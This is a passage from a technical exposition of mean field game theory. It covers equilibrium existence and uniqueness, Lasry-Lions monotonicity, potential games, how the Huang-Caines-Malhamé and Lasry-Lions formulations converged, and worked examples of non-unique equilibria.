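The tracking example has a long-run version in which one can watch the limit arrive. (The players live on a line, not in a box, but their wish to be near zero keeps them together.) Take γ = ½ and let each player's target be γ times the average position of the other N − 1. In equilibrium everyone uses the rule α = −√q·x, whatever N is, and each position has long-run variance σ²/(2√q). The others' average still fluctuates around zero, which adds a little to everybody's cost, so that

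λᵢ = ½√q·σ² · (1 + 1/(8(N − 1))).

With 11 players the cost is 1.25% above its limit, and with 1,001 players it is 0.0125% above.

Limits of this kind take a good deal of technical work to prove, but Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2019), in *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games*, don't find them entirely surprising, because the players ignore one another's positions in the finite game just as they do in the limit. In their own example, each player instead sees where all the others are and remembers where they have been. The cost F depends only on how the other players are distributed, not on one's own position. In the mean field game, no player can change their own F, so each minimises only their control cost, and there is exactly one equilibrium.

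When players can remember past positions, the finite game has many more equilibria. Suppose the players settle on a steady pattern of movement. Over an unlimited time the noise averages out, so a player's past positions show whether that player is following the pattern. If not, the others can move to a distribution that makes F nearly as large as possible, which raises the deviator's cost for ever. The time taken to detect the deviation doesn't matter, because no finite period affects a long-run average. Cardaliaguet and Rainer show that any cost from the planner's optimum up to (but not including) the lowest possible control cost plus the maximum of F is a limit of Nash equilibrium costs as N grows. The mean field cost lies in that range and, unless F is constant, strictly above the planner's optimum, so the players' threats may leave everyone better off than in the mean field equilibrium.

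This result depends on the infinite horizon. Over a finite period, with noise in every player's motion, equilibria with memory do converge to mean field equilibria. Cardaliaguet and Rainer also left open the case of a long-run game in which players react to the others' current positions but remember nothing.

### The system over a finite period

Lasry and Lions (2006), in *Jeux à champ moyen. II*, turned to games with a final time T. Time now stays in the equations, and the pair becomes the *mean field game system*:

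−∂ₜu − (σ²/2)Δu + H(x,∇u) = F(x,m), with u(T,x) = G(x,m(T)),

∂ₜm − (σ²/2)Δm − ∇·(m ∇ₚH(x,∇u)) = 0, with m(0,x) = m₀(x).

The top line is the HJB equation. Written as −∂ₜu = F + (σ²/2)Δu − H, it gives the rate at which a player's expected remaining cost u falls over time at a fixed position. F is the running cost of being at that position, given where the crowd is. The Δu term is the effect of noise. It is positive where u curves upward, because there a random step in one direction adds more to the cost than an equal step in the other direction removes. H is the rate at which the player saves by steering optimally, minus the cost of the effort.

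The bottom equation is the Fokker-Planck equation with the best velocity, −∇ₚH(x,∇u), in place of α. If the ground varies, so that the control cost is ½w(x)|a|², then H = |p|²/(2w(x)) and the best velocity is −∇u/w(x). A walker on sand with w = 2 goes half as fast as one on pavement with w = 1 for the same slope in u.

If F and G do not depend on m, one can solve the top equation for u and then the bottom one for m. Otherwise neither can be solved on its own, because u depends on the crowd's future distribution through F and on m(T) through its final condition, while m depends on u. A solution is a pair (u,m) that satisfies both equations, and it describes a mean field equilibrium.

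Lions lists classical equations that the system contains as special cases in *Équations aux dérivées partielles et applications*, his summary of his 2008–09 lectures in Paris. The heat equation is the easiest to check. If F = 0, G = 0 and the control cost is ½|a|², players have no reason to move, so u = 0 and the bottom equation becomes ∂ₜm = (σ²/2)Δm. His list also includes the equations of compressible fluids and of optimal transport, the problem of moving a mass from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost.

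### A solution exists

In their second note, Lasry and Lions proved that the system has a solution under general conditions. Cardaliaguet gives a proof for the control cost ½|a|², assuming that F and G are bounded and change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in position or distribution.

Suppose walkers have 100 seconds left, and a step of 1 metre changes F by at most 0.02 per second and G by at most 1. Take two walkers who start 1 metre apart, and let the second copy every move of the first, with the same jitter. They stay 1 metre apart, so the second's total cost is at most 0.02 × 100 + 1 = 3 higher than the first's. The slope of u is therefore at most 3, and a walker who responds optimally never steers faster than 3 metres a second, whatever crowd they expect.

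A population of such walkers cannot change abruptly. Between times s and t, steering moves each walker at most 3|t − s| metres, and on a line the noise adds at most σ√|t − s| on average. Consider the set of all crowd histories that start from m₀ and satisfy this limit and a similar bound on the crowd's spread. The set is convex, because a mixture of two such histories is another one. It is also compact, meaning that every infinite sequence of histories in it has a subsequence that converges to a history in the set. When the walkers respond to a forecast from the set, the resulting crowd history is also in the set, and a small change in the forecast changes that history only slightly. By Schauder's fixed point theorem, a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself, so at least one forecast in the set matches the crowd history it produces.

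In the one-dimensional case of Schauder's theorem, a continuous curve that goes from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. It may do so more than once, as x²(3 − 2x) does at 0, ½ and 1, so the theorem gives existence but not uniqueness. It also gives no method for finding a solution. The contraction argument of Huang, Caines and Malhamé gives existence, uniqueness and a method. In one dimension, uniqueness holds because a curve with slope below 1 everywhere cannot meet the diagonal twice. But unlike Schauder's theorem, the contraction argument requires a short horizon or a weak enough influence of the crowd.

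The assumptions still exclude some natural costs. They rule out the tracking cost because it is unbounded, but that game can be solved explicitly, so it does not need a general theorem. The exclusion of the crowding cost c·m(x) is more serious. Moving people by a centimetre can double the density at a point, so a tiny change in the distribution can cause a large change in cost. Averaging the density over a small neighbourhood fixes this. For costs that depend on the density at the exact point, Cardaliaguet and Porretta use different methods. They also extend the existence theorem to Hamiltonians in which the crowd affects the cost of speed, provided the dependence on the distribution is smooth.

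### When there is only one

Suppose that a game has two equilibria, with populations m₁ and m₂ that start from the same m₀. In the first, players who respond to m₁ cannot do better by switching to the strategy of the second, and in the second the same holds in reverse. Write down these two inequalities and add them. Each strategy's control cost appears once on each side, because it does not depend on the crowd, and so it cancels. Apart from a similar term for G, this leaves

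∫₀ᵀ ∫ (F(x,m₁) − F(x,m₂)) (m₁ − m₂) dx dt ≤ 0.

If F is such that the inner integral is positive for any two different distributions, there cannot be two equilibria. Cardaliaguet uses this exchange for games that people play once. Lasry and Lions found that the weaker requirement

∫ (F(x,m₁) − F(x,m₂)) (m₁ − m₂) dx ≥ 0 for all m₁ and m₂,

together with the same requirement on G, is enough over time, because the control cost supplies the missing strictness. The requirement is now called *Lasry-Lions monotonicity*.

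The proof follows one number through time. Let (u₁,m₁) and (u₂,m₂) be two solutions, and let

I(t) = ∫ (u₁ − u₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx.

Differentiate I and replace the time derivatives by what the equations prescribe for them. The noise terms are −(σ²/2)Δ(u₁ − u₂) multiplied by m₁ − m₂, and +(σ²/2)Δ(m₁ − m₂) multiplied by u₁ − u₂. They cancel after two integrations by parts. This happens only because one equation runs backward and the other forward, which gives the two terms opposite signs. One more integration by parts in the transport term leaves

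−dI/dt = ∫ (F(x,m₁) − F(x,m₂))(m₁ − m₂) dx + ∫ m₁D₁ dx + ∫ m₂D₂ dx,

where

D₁ = H(x,∇u₂) − H(x,∇u₁) − ∇ₚH(x,∇u₁)·(∇u₂ − ∇u₁),

and D₂ is the same with 1 and 2 exchanged. D₁ measures how far H lies above its own tangent. H is a maximum of functions that are linear in p, so it is convex in p and D₁ and D₂ cannot be negative. When H = ½|p|², both equal ½|∇u₁ − ∇u₂|². Monotonicity makes the integral with F non-negative as well. So I(t) never increases.

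At time 0 both populations are m₀, so I(0) = 0. At time T the value functions equal the final costs, so I(T) is the integral of (G(x,m₁(T)) − G(x,m₂(T)))(m₁(T) − m₂(T)), which is at least zero because G is monotone. Since I(t) never increases, it must be zero throughout.

Then every term on the right must be zero too. For H = ½|p|², this means ∇u₁ = ∇u₂ wherever there are players, and the noise ensures that there are players everywhere. The two populations therefore start from the same distribution and move at the same velocity, so m₁ = m₂. The value functions then solve the same HJB equation with the same final cost, so u₁ = u₂. The same argument works for any H that is strictly convex in p.

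This holds for a game of any length and for any strength of the crowd's influence, but the cancellation requires the control cost to be separate from the population cost. When a crowd makes walking harder, H depends on m and extra terms appear. Cardaliaguet and Porretta know of no general criterion for such games over long horizons, apart from one that Lions gave in his 2010 lectures for costs that depend on the density at the player's own position.

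### Costs that push people apart

Monotonicity requires, roughly, that places more crowded under one distribution than under another also cost more under it. Suppose a population is split between two rooms, and the cost of a room is c times the share of people in it. With a 70–30 split instead of an even one, the first room's share is 0.2 higher and its cost 0.2c higher, while the second room's share is 0.2 lower and its cost 0.2c lower. Multiplying the two differences for each room and adding the products gives 0.08c. For the general cost c·m(x) + U(x), the corresponding integral is c∫(m₁ − m₂)² dx, which is positive when c is positive and people avoid company, and negative when c is negative and they seek it. The fixed cost U cancels, so it may take any form.

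A cost that rises with crowding can still fail the monotonicity condition. Suppose the cost F at x is the fraction of the population within 1 metre of x, and take three spots in a row, 0.75 metres apart. In one arrangement half the people stand at each end, and in another everyone stands in the middle. Each end spot has more people in the first arrangement (½ against none) but a lower cost (½ against 1), because in the second everyone in the middle is within a metre of the end. The cost in the middle is 1 either way. Multiplying the difference in population by the difference in cost at each spot and adding the results gives 2 × ½ × (−½) = −½, which is negative, so monotonicity fails.

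Cardaliaguet and Porretta note that only some ways of blurring the density keep the condition. In one that always does, they blur the density, apply an increasing function, then blur the result in the same way. Blurring twice over half a metre on a line gives a person at distance r a weight of 1 − r up to 1 metre and zero beyond. The sum on the three spots is now +1.

For the tracking cost ½q(x − γz)², the only term that depends on both x and the population is −qγxz, so the integral is −qγ(z₁ − z₂)², where z₁ and z₂ are the two means. It is non-negative exactly when γ ≤ 0, which is the case of firms that want to produce less when the others produce more. At γ = ½, players want to stay near one another and monotonicity fails, but the explicit formula for the mean shows that the game still has only one solution, so monotonicity is not necessary for uniqueness. The contraction argument covers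 this case, because the rounds of best responses converge. At γ = −3 the rounds overshoot, but monotonicity guarantees that the equilibrium is unique. Games that satisfy neither the contraction condition nor monotonicity can have several equilibria.

Uniqueness also makes the full sequence of N-player equilibria converge in the long-run problem. Compactness alone gives convergence only along subsequences, which might have different limits. If the limiting pair of equations has only one solution, all these subsequences converge to it.

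### One optimisation in place of a game

Lasry and Lions's second note also interprets the system as an optimal control problem. This interpretation applies to *potential games*, in which the population cost F is the derivative of a functional 𝓕 of the distribution, so moving a small mass of players from y to x changes 𝓕 by that mass times F(x,m) − F(y,m). The final cost G must likewise be the derivative of a functional 𝓖.

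Suppose F(x,m) = ∫φ(x,y) m(y) dy, where φ(x,y) is the nuisance a person at y causes a person at x. If the nuisance is mutual, so that φ(x,y) = φ(y,x), then F has the potential 𝓕(m) = ½∬φ(x,y) m(x) m(y) dx dy. Smoke that drifts downwind is not a mutual nuisance, because the person upwind suffers nothing in return, so the corresponding F has no potential.

Now imagine a single controller who chooses the velocity v(t,x) of the whole population and minimises

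∫₀ᵀ ( ∫ ½|v|² m dx + 𝓕(m(t)) ) dt + 𝓖(m(T)),

subject to the Fokker-Planck equation with velocity v and starting density m₀. Attach to that constraint a multiplier u(t,x), the price of having one more player at x at time t. At a minimum, a small change in v must make no first-order difference, and this gives v = −∇u. A small change in m must make none either, which gives

−∂ₜu − (σ²/2)Δu − v·∇u = ½|v|² + F(x,m), with u(T,x) = G(x,m(T)).

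Substituting v = −∇u turns this equation into the HJB equation of the game. The multiplier is the value function of a single player, and the optimality conditions of the one controller are the mean field game system. Cardaliaguet proves this for smooth minimisers with positive density.

This replaces the search for a forecast that proves correct when players act on it with a minimisation, which is often easier. If F is monotone, 𝓕 is convex and every solution of the system is a minimum. If F is not monotone, the system may have solutions that are not minima, but they are still equilibria.

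It is tempting to conclude that the players jointly achieve the best outcome for the group. They generally don't, because the functional that they minimise together is not the sum of their costs. A planner who cared about everybody would use ∫F(x,m) m dx where the potential problem has 𝓕(m). With mutual nuisance, the planner counts each pair of people twice, since both suffer, and 𝓕 counts each pair once. The difference shows up in the crowding, logarithmic and tracking costs (terms that no strategy can change are left out):

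| Population cost F(x,m) | Potential 𝓕(m) | Planner's population cost |
|---|---|---|
| c·m(x) | ½c∫m² dx | c∫m² dx |
| log m(x) | ∫m log m dx | ∫m log m dx |
| ½q(x − γz)² | ½q∫x²m dx − ½qγz² | ½q∫x²m dx − ½q(2γ − γ²)z² |

For the crowding cost, the planner's solution is the equilibrium of a different game, in which people pay 2c·m(x). The additional c·m(x) works like a toll equal to the nuisance a person causes to those already there. For the logarithmic cost, this toll is the same everywhere, so it changes nobody's behaviour and the equilibrium is optimal for the group.

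In the tracking example, minimising the potential gives exactly the path of the mean in the game, but the minimum value is not any player's cost. With q = 1, γ = ½ and T = 2, the mean contributes 0.314z₀² to that minimum but only 0.209z₀² to each player's cost.

Potential games are older than mean field games. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied them for finitely many players, using a different definition. Their potential is a function Φ of everyone's strategies, and when one player alone switches, Φ changes by the same amount as that player's cost. Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, connect the two definitions. They allow the two changes to differ by up to α. If Φ is at its minimum, no player can gain more than α by deviating, because a larger gain would lower Φ too. They then let the number of players N grow and show that, if the errors α tend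 to zero, Φ divided by N converges to the objective of the single controller. They also prove that the errors vanish exactly when the usual conditions for a potential mean field game hold.

The tracking game has an exact potential for every N, with α = 0, as long as the others do not react to a player's deviation. Its running cost is

Σᵢ (½αᵢ² + ½qxᵢ²) − (qγ/(N − 1)) Σ₍ᵢ₍ⱼ₎ xᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum runs over pairs of players, each counted once. Divided by N, that last term tends to −½qγz², as in the table. The theorem of Guo and colleagues covers much more, including noise that hits all players at once and costs that mix states and controls. There the limit may require players to randomise their controls, even if no player in the finite games does so.

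## How the two formulations were found to describe one model, 2006–2013

Huang, Malhamé and Caines published their nonlinear theory in 2006, the year of Lasry and Lions's two notes. By the end of 2008, the three engineers had seen the connection. Their paper *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle* describes the French work as a closely related approach, and its title adds "Mean Field" to their own term, NCE (Nash certainty equivalence). The two theories contain the same equations, but the results proved about them differ.

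### The same equations

The comparison is simplest for games that both theories cover. In the 2006 model of Huang and colleagues, suppose that all players belong to one class, that the control is the speed, and that the running cost is L(x,α) plus the average of a nuisance φ(x,y) over the positions y of the other players. This is Lasry and Lions's game over a finite period, with F(x,m) = ∫φ(x,y) m(y) dy and no final cost. (Huang and colleagues also confine the control to a fixed interval, which makes no difference if the interval is wide enough.) The parts then correspond as follows:

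| Part of the model | Huang and colleagues | Lasry and Lions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted crowd | a flow of distributions, one for each moment | the density m(t,x) |
| Lowest cost still to come | value function of a player who takes the flow as given | u(t,x) |
| Best speed | the minimiser in the HJB equation | −∇ₚH(x,∇u) |
| Crowd that results | closed-loop McKean-Vlasov equation | Fokker-Planck equation |
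| Correct prediction | the flow is the law of the McKean-Vlasov solution | the same m stands in both equations |

Most rows differ only in notation, but the McKean-Vlasov equation describes one random player, while the Fokker-Planck equation describes a density. For L = ½|α|² the player moves according to dX = −∇u(t,X) dt + σ dW. The density of X then solves the Fokker-Planck equation, by the same test-function calculation that gave the equation for a crowd. Conversely, suppose a density m solves the Fokker-Planck equation, and one player starts at a random point drawn from m₀ and moves at the same velocity. This player's density solves the same equation with the same initial density. If the velocity is smooth enough, the equation has only one solution, so the player's density is m. Any solution of one formulation therefore gives a solution of the other.

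Outside the shared games, neither model contains the other. Huang and colleagues allow several classes of players, and their crowd can affect a player's movement as well as the player's costs. But they add up the influence of the other players one at a time, so the population cost has to be an average over pairs. Lasry and Lions also allow other costs, such as one that rises steeply once the number of players nearby passes a comfortable level. Huang and colleagues write down a more general cost that would include this, but they do not analyse it. They also restrict players to one-dimensional states, while Lasry and Lions allow any number of dimensions.

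Neither group's condition for a unique solution implies the other's. In the tracking example, only the contraction argument covers γ = ½, and only monotonicity covers γ = −3.

### Two theorems in opposite directions

Huang, Caines and Malhamé's theorem goes from the limit to finite games. Lasry and Lions's theorem goes in the opposite direction, and neither implies the other.

Suppose that N people each decide once whether to join a club. Staying out costs nothing, and a member's cost is minus the fraction of all N people who are members. The first person to join an empty club lowers their cost by only 1/N, so "nobody joins" is a 1/N-Nash equilibrium. In the limit of infinitely many people, a lone member gains nothing, and "nobody joins" is an exact equilibrium. But in every finite game, joining is better whatever the others do, so the only exact equilibrium is that everyone joins, at a cost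 of −1 each. No sequence of exact equilibria therefore approaches the empty club, and a theorem about the limits of exact equilibria would cover only the full one.

The opposite mismatch occurs in Cardaliaguet and Rainer's long-run game. For every N, it is an equilibrium for all players to use the mean field strategy, but some equilibria sustained by threats converge to outcomes that do not solve the mean field game system.

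### A game in which the two routes meet

Bardi (2012), in *Explicit Solutions of Some Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games*, studied long-run games that one can solve by hand both for N players and in the limit. In a simple member of this family, players move along a line and player i has the running cost

½(αⁱ)² + (xⁱ − 3)² + (β/N)(xⁱ − 3) Σ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ xʲ.

Every player would like to be at 3. If β is positive, a player gains more by staying to the left of 3 the farther right the others are. Bardi interprets a positive β as a penalty for imitating one's peers and a negative β as a reward for it.

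To solve the finite game, Bardi inserts a quadratic value function and a normal density into Lasry and Lions's N pairs of equations. The terms in x² determine how widely a player's position varies, the terms in x determine its mean, and the remaining terms determine the cost. In equilibrium everyone moves at the speed −√2·(x − μ_N), where

μ_N = 6 / (2 + β(N − 1)/N).

With β = 1, two players gather around 2.4, 11 players around 2.06, and 101 players around 2.007. The limit is 2, and Bardi checks that the limiting value function and density solve Lasry and Lions's pair of equations.

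Huang, Caines and Malhamé would instead start from a forecast, ẑ, of the other players' mean. A player's best response is to centre their own position on 3 − ẑ/2. The forecast is correct when ẑ = 3 − ẑ/2, which again gives 2. If 101 players all use the rule for the limit, −√2·(x − 2), the best centre for any one of them is 2 + 1/101, and moving there lowers that player's cost by 1/101², or about 0.0001. In this game the exact equilibria converge to the limit, and the limit strategy is almost an equilibrium.

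By Lasry and Lions's monotonicity argument, the limit has only one solution when β ≥ 0. For negative β other than −2, it has exactly one solution with a quadratic value function and a normal density. At β = −2, every finite game has an equilibrium, but its mean is 3N (30 for ten players and 3,000 for a thousand), so the equilibria do not converge as N grows. In the limit, each player wants to be 3 units to the right of the average, which is impossible for all of them at once.

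Bardi's players may react only to their own noise, which removes much of the difficulty of a finite game.

### A game in which they part

In their 2019 paper *Linear quadratic mean field games*, Minyi Huang and Mengjie Zhou compared the two routes for players who see everyone's state. They defined *asymptotic solvability* to mean that the equations for the N-player equilibrium have solutions over the whole period for every sufficiently large N, with coefficients that stay bounded in a suitable sense as N grows. They proved that this holds exactly when one Riccati equation, whose size does not depend on N, has a solution from 0 to T.

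The tracking example shows what can happen if γ is above 1, so that players want to be farther from zero than the average player is. With full-state rules, a player's speed in the limit is −Πx − Λz, where z is the actual mean at that moment, not a forecast. The mean then moves at the speed −Pz, with P = Π + Λ, and Huang and Zhou's condition becomes

P′ = P² + q(γ − 1), with P(T) = 0.

For q = 1 and γ = 2, the solution is P(t) = −tan(T − t). It becomes infinite when the time left is π/2 (about 1.57), so the N-player route works only for games shorter than that.

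The forecast route leads to the equation z″ = −z, with z(0) = z₀ and z′(T) = 0. Its solution is z(t) = z₀·cos(T − t)/cos T, which also makes sense for most longer games:

| Horizon T (q = 1, γ = 2) | Does the contraction argument work? | Are the N-player games asymptotically solvable? | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.32 | yes | yes | one |
| from 1.32 to just under 1.57 | no | yes | one |
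| π/2 ≈ 1.57 | no | no | none if z₀ ≠ 0, infinitely many if z₀ = 0 |
| above 1.57 | no | no | one, except at 3π/2, 5π/2 and so on |

Huang and Zhou prove that the order in this table applies generally to linear-quadratic games over a finite period. If the contraction condition holds, the N-player games are asymptotically solvable. If they are asymptotically solvable, exactly one forecast comes true, and the two routes give the same strategies. Neither implication is true in reverse. In Huang and Zhou's example, where the crowd also affects how players move, the two routes stop agreeing at a horizon of about 33.59.

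When T = 2 and the mean starts at 1, it crosses zero at time 0.43 and ends at −2.40. Everyone moves to the other side because everyone expects the others to. At the crossing, 1.57 units of time remain, and zero is the only mean from which the game can then continue in equilibrium. A forecast is a single path from a single starting mean, so it can pass through zero at exactly that time. A full-state rule has to give a speed for every possible mean at every moment, and at time 0.43 no finite speed works for any mean other than zero.

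### One random player in place of two equations

The probabilists René Carmona and François Delarue gave the two theories a common language. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games* (2012), they follow the steps of Nash certainty equivalence, although they present them as Lasry and Lions's strategy and credit the other group with a similar one. Their innovation is to solve the control problem without the HJB equation.

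Suppose that something nudges a player slightly off course at time t, and that the player carries on with the same controls. The player then stays off course by the same amount until T. For a small nudge, the running cost changes at every later moment in proportion to ∇F, and the final cost in proportion to ∇G. Let Y(t) be the expected total effect per unit of displacement:

Y(t) = E[ ∇G(X(T),m(T)) + ∫ₜᵀ ∇F(X(s),m(s)) ds | everything up to time t ].

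If L = ½|α|², the best speed is −Y. This gives a *forward-backward stochastic differential equation*:

dX = −Y dt + σ dW, with X(0) drawn from m₀,

dY = −∇F(X,m) dt + Z dW, with Y(T) = ∇G(X(T),m(T)).

X has a known starting distribution and Y has a known final condition, but at time t, Y may depend only on noise that has already occurred. The term Z dW makes this possible by revising the estimate Y as new noise arrives, so Z is a third unknown, along with X and Y.

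Replacing the given forecast m(t) with the law of X(t) turns the system into an equation of McKean-Vlasov type, whose solutions are mean field equilibria. The law of X is the density m of Lasry and Lions. If u is smooth, Y is the gradient ∇u at the player's current position, and Z is σ times the matrix of second derivatives of u there. The equation for X corresponds to the Fokker-Planck equation, and the equation for Y corresponds to the HJB equation.

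In the tracking example, ∇F is q(X − γz). Averaging both equations removes the noise terms and leaves z′ = −y and y′ = −q(1 − γ)z, with y(T) = 0, where y is the mean of Y. Together they give z″ = q(1 − γ)z and z′(T) = 0, the same result as before, without using a value function or a density. The full solution has Y = ΠX + s and Z = σΠ.

The law of X must enter the equations only after the player has optimised. When a planner moves everybody at once, a small change also shifts the mean, so the equation for Y needs another term. Here that term turns y′ into −q(1 − γ)²z, which gives the planner's slower path. Carmona and Delarue's *Probabilistic Theory of Mean Field Games with Applications I* has a chapter on these planner's problems, under the name mean field optimal control.

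In their 2012 paper, Carmona and Delarue prove that the combined system has a solution. They begin with bounded coefficients and Schauder's theorem, as Cardaliaguet does, then extend the result to coefficients that grow linearly, because the bounded case excludes some linear-quadratic games already studied. Their result allows the crowd to affect the players' motion and does not require noise in every direction. They also prove that the resulting strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium for N players, and estimate how fast ε shrinks as N grows. Huang, Caines and Malhamé's theorem also goes from the limit to the N-player game, but Carmona and Delarue prove their result for a game taken from Lasry and Lions.

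In return, they need costs that are convex in the player's position as well as in the control. The tracking cost has this property. The cost in the walker's detour does not, because a crowd between the walker and the door makes the cost higher there than on either side. When the costs are convex and the control cost is ½|α|², a player who uses a control β instead of the best control α against the same forecast has an expected cost at least ½E∫|β − α|² dt higher.

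### One name

Lasry and Lions introduced the term "mean field games" in about 2005, according to Cardaliaguet, whose course notes credit Caines's group with related ideas under the name Nash certainty equivalence. At first, Caines's group used the term only for the French work. In a lecture, Caines (2009) listed "Mean Field Games" under current related work and described it as the stochastic control of systems with many agents, with applications to finance. Caines (2012) titled a lecture on his own group's theory *ε-Nash Mean Field Games*, but kept Nash certainty equivalence as the name of the method.

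In 2013 researchers from the two traditions together introduced a special issue of a journal on dynamic games. Their *Preface* (Bardi, Caines and Capuzzo Dolcetta, 2013) traces the theory to two independent origins and says that Huang, Caines and Malhamé first derived "the MFG equations" for linear-quadratic games. The French name, mean field games, now also covered work that had begun before the name existed. Caines used that name again for his entry *Mean Field Games* (2014) in the Encyclopedia of Systems and Control, which defines the theory by its HJB and Fokker-Planck equations, linked by the distribution of a typical player's state.

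Carmona and Delarue write in their book that the older term "fell from grace". They do not explain why, but their account of how people learned the subject suggests a reason. Lions taught it at the Collège de France in lectures that anyone could watch online, and Cardaliaguet wrote notes from them. The notes never appeared in print, but Carmona and Delarue say they had a tremendous impact when there was little else to read. Many newcomers would therefore have first met the subject under the French name.

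## Why the forward-backward equations are hard, 2006–2026

Each of the two equations in the mean field game system is manageable alone, but solving them together is hard because the density is given at time 0 and the value function at time T.

### Stepping through time

We normally solve an evolution equation in small time steps. If we know the temperature along a metal bar now, we can use the heat equation to compute it a second later, then a second after that. In a mean field game we know the density at time 0, but the first step also requires the players' speeds, which depend on the value function at time 0. That function depends on the whole game up to time T, including the final cost G(x,m(T)), and we don't yet know the final density m(T).

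An obvious remedy is to guess the value function at time 0, step both equations forward, and adjust the guess until u matches the final cost at T. This works well for the mean in the tracking example, where one guesses the initial speed of the mean, steps z″ = q(1 − γ)z forward, and checks whether z′(T) = 0. It also works when players only switch between two states, such as two rival products, and prefer the more popular one. *On non-uniqueness in mean field games* (2019) reduces such a game to one equation for the difference between the two states' values, and counts the equilibria by trying every starting slope, several of which can fit. Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, likewise found all the equilibria of a symmetric two-state game in which players follow the crowd.

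When the state is continuous, the unknown is a whole function, and stepping forward ruins any guess that is not perfect. Solve the HJB equation for the time derivative:

∂ₜu = −(σ²/2)Δu + ½|∇u|² − F(x,m).

The sign in front of Δu is the opposite of the sign in the heat equation. A small ripple in u proportional to cos(kx) therefore grows at the rate σ²k²/2, because the second derivative of cos(kx) is −k²cos(kx). After a time t it is exp(σ²k²t/2) times as large. For σ = 1, k = 10 and t = 1 this factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, typical of 16-digit arithmetic, would grow to about 500,000. A finer grid makes the problem worse because it can represent shorter ripples, which grow faster. For k = 20 the factor is 7 × 10⁸⁶.

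The HJB equation shrinks the same ripple by the same factor when run backward. The Fokker-Planck equation has the opposite sign, so it smooths ripples only when run forward. The two equations therefore can't be stepped safely in the same direction.

Bonnemain and colleagues point out another consequence of having data at both ends. Some games have a conserved quantity, like the energy of a thrown ball, but it can't be computed from the crowd's starting position alone. In the tracking example, this quantity is ½(z′)² − ½q(1 − γ)z². With q = 1, γ = ½ and the same starting position z₀ = 1, it equals −0.157 in a game of length 1 and −0.053 in a game of length 2.

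### Why short games are easier

In a short game the crowd cannot move far from where it started, so a wrong forecast has little effect. In the tracking example, one round of best responses multiplies the largest forecast error by at most about |γ|qT²/2 when T is small. Even with γ = 20, a strong dependence on the mean, this factor is only 0.1 when q = 1 and T = 0.1. Repeated rounds then converge quickly to the only equilibrium.

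In *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games* (2017), Bardi and Fischer proved a general theorem of this kind, inspired by a lecture that Lions gave in January 2009. The theorem does not require Lasry-Lions monotonicity, the condition that crowded places be less attractive. It also covers long horizons if the costs depend weakly enough on the density. But the Hamiltonian must be smooth, which means the best speed must change gradually as the slope of the value function changes.

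Bardi and Fischer also show what happens without this smoothness. In one of their games, players choose any speed between −1 and 1, and their only cost is −Mx, where x is a player's final position and M is the mean of all final positions. If players expect M to be positive, however slightly, they all move right at full speed, and if they expect it to be negative, they all move left at full speed. When the starting mean is 0, both expectations come true, and so does the expectation that everyone stays put. These three equilibria exist however short the game is, because the best speed still jumps from −1 to 1 as the expected M passes zero.

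### A crowd that chases itself

When effort is costly, trouble starts only at a certain horizon. In the tracking example with γ above 1, write ω² = q(γ − 1). The equation for the mean becomes z″ = −ω²z, and its solution is

z(t) = z₀ · cos(ω(T − t)) / cos(ωT).

For q = 1 and γ = 2, ω is 1 and the mean ends at z₀/cos T, which is 1.9 z₀ for T = 1, 14 z₀ for T = 1.5 and about 1,256 z₀ for T = 1.57. When ωT = π/2, the cosine is zero. The game then has no equilibrium if z₀ ≠ 0. If z₀ = 0, it has infinitely many, given by the paths z(t) = A·sin(ωt) for every number A.

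These two results have the same cause. At this horizon, if players expect the mean to follow A·sin(ωt), their responses produce exactly that path, whatever A is. A nonzero starting mean adds a further displacement to the expected one, so the actual mean always exceeds the forecast in that direction and no forecast can match it.

The existence theorem of Lasry and Lions does not cover this game, because the tracking cost is unbounded and players may move as fast as they like. A speed limit changes the picture. Bardi and Fischer put an effort cost into their game with speeds between −1 and 1. If that cost is ½α², the best speed is M when M lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise 1 or −1 according to the sign of M. Call this speed cap(M). A forecast M comes true if

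M = M₀ + T·cap(M),

where M₀ is the starting mean. Below T = 1 this equation has exactly one solution. At T = 1 it has one solution if M₀ is not zero, and if M₀ = 0 every M from −1 to 1 is a solution. Above T = 1 it has three solutions when |M₀| is less than T − 1.

With T = 2 and a starting mean of 0.5, the game has three equilibria. The crowd can run right at full speed and end at a mean of 2.5, run left at full speed and end at −1.5, or drift left at half speed and end at −0.5. The average cost per player is −5.25 in the first case, −1.25 in the second and 0 in the third. A population that expects the drift is stuck in the most costly of the three, because no player can do better by changing course alone. With unlimited speeds the drift would be the only equilibrium, so the speed limit adds the other two.

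Bardi and Fischer use examples like these to argue that Lasry and Lions's condition cannot be weakened much. If the running cost is a·x times the mean and the final cost is b·x times the mean, the equilibrium is unique whenever a > 0 and b ≥ 0. If a ≤ 0 and b < 0, there can be several equilibria, as in the game with free effort.

### Crowds that sway

In these examples the equilibria differ in the mean. Cirant (2017), in *On the existence of oscillating solutions in non-monotone Mean-Field Games*, found equilibria that differ in the shape of the crowd. In one example, people who like company move in a corridor of length 1 with walls at both ends. They start evenly spread, and the final cost is zero. Staying evenly spread is always an equilibrium, because no spot is then better than another. Cirant asked whether there are also equilibria in which the crowd becomes uneven.

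Let b be the rate at which the cost of a spot falls as its density rises above the average. With σ = 1, Cirant's theorem covers b between about 2.5 and 9.9. At smaller values, noise spreads people out too strongly for the effect to occur. Within this range, a small lean of the crowd toward one end oscillates in time, much like the mean in the tracking example, and it fits the conditions at the start and end times only for certain horizons T. For b = 5 these are T ≈ 0.47, 1.10, 1.73 and so on, about 0.63 apart. At each, a branch of new equilibria splits off from the even spread. On the third branch, near the split, the crowd gathers slightly at one end, moves to the other and comes back.

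The length of one sway depends on b, the corridor and the noise, but not on how long the game lasts. A long enough game can therefore have equilibria with any number of sways. In games where people avoid crowds, the population instead settles near one steady state. Cirant proved the result for two populations, of which a single crowd is a special case. The proof describes the new equilibria only close to the splitting horizons, but in Cirant's numerical experiments the swaying persisted well beyond them.

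### Games with no equilibrium

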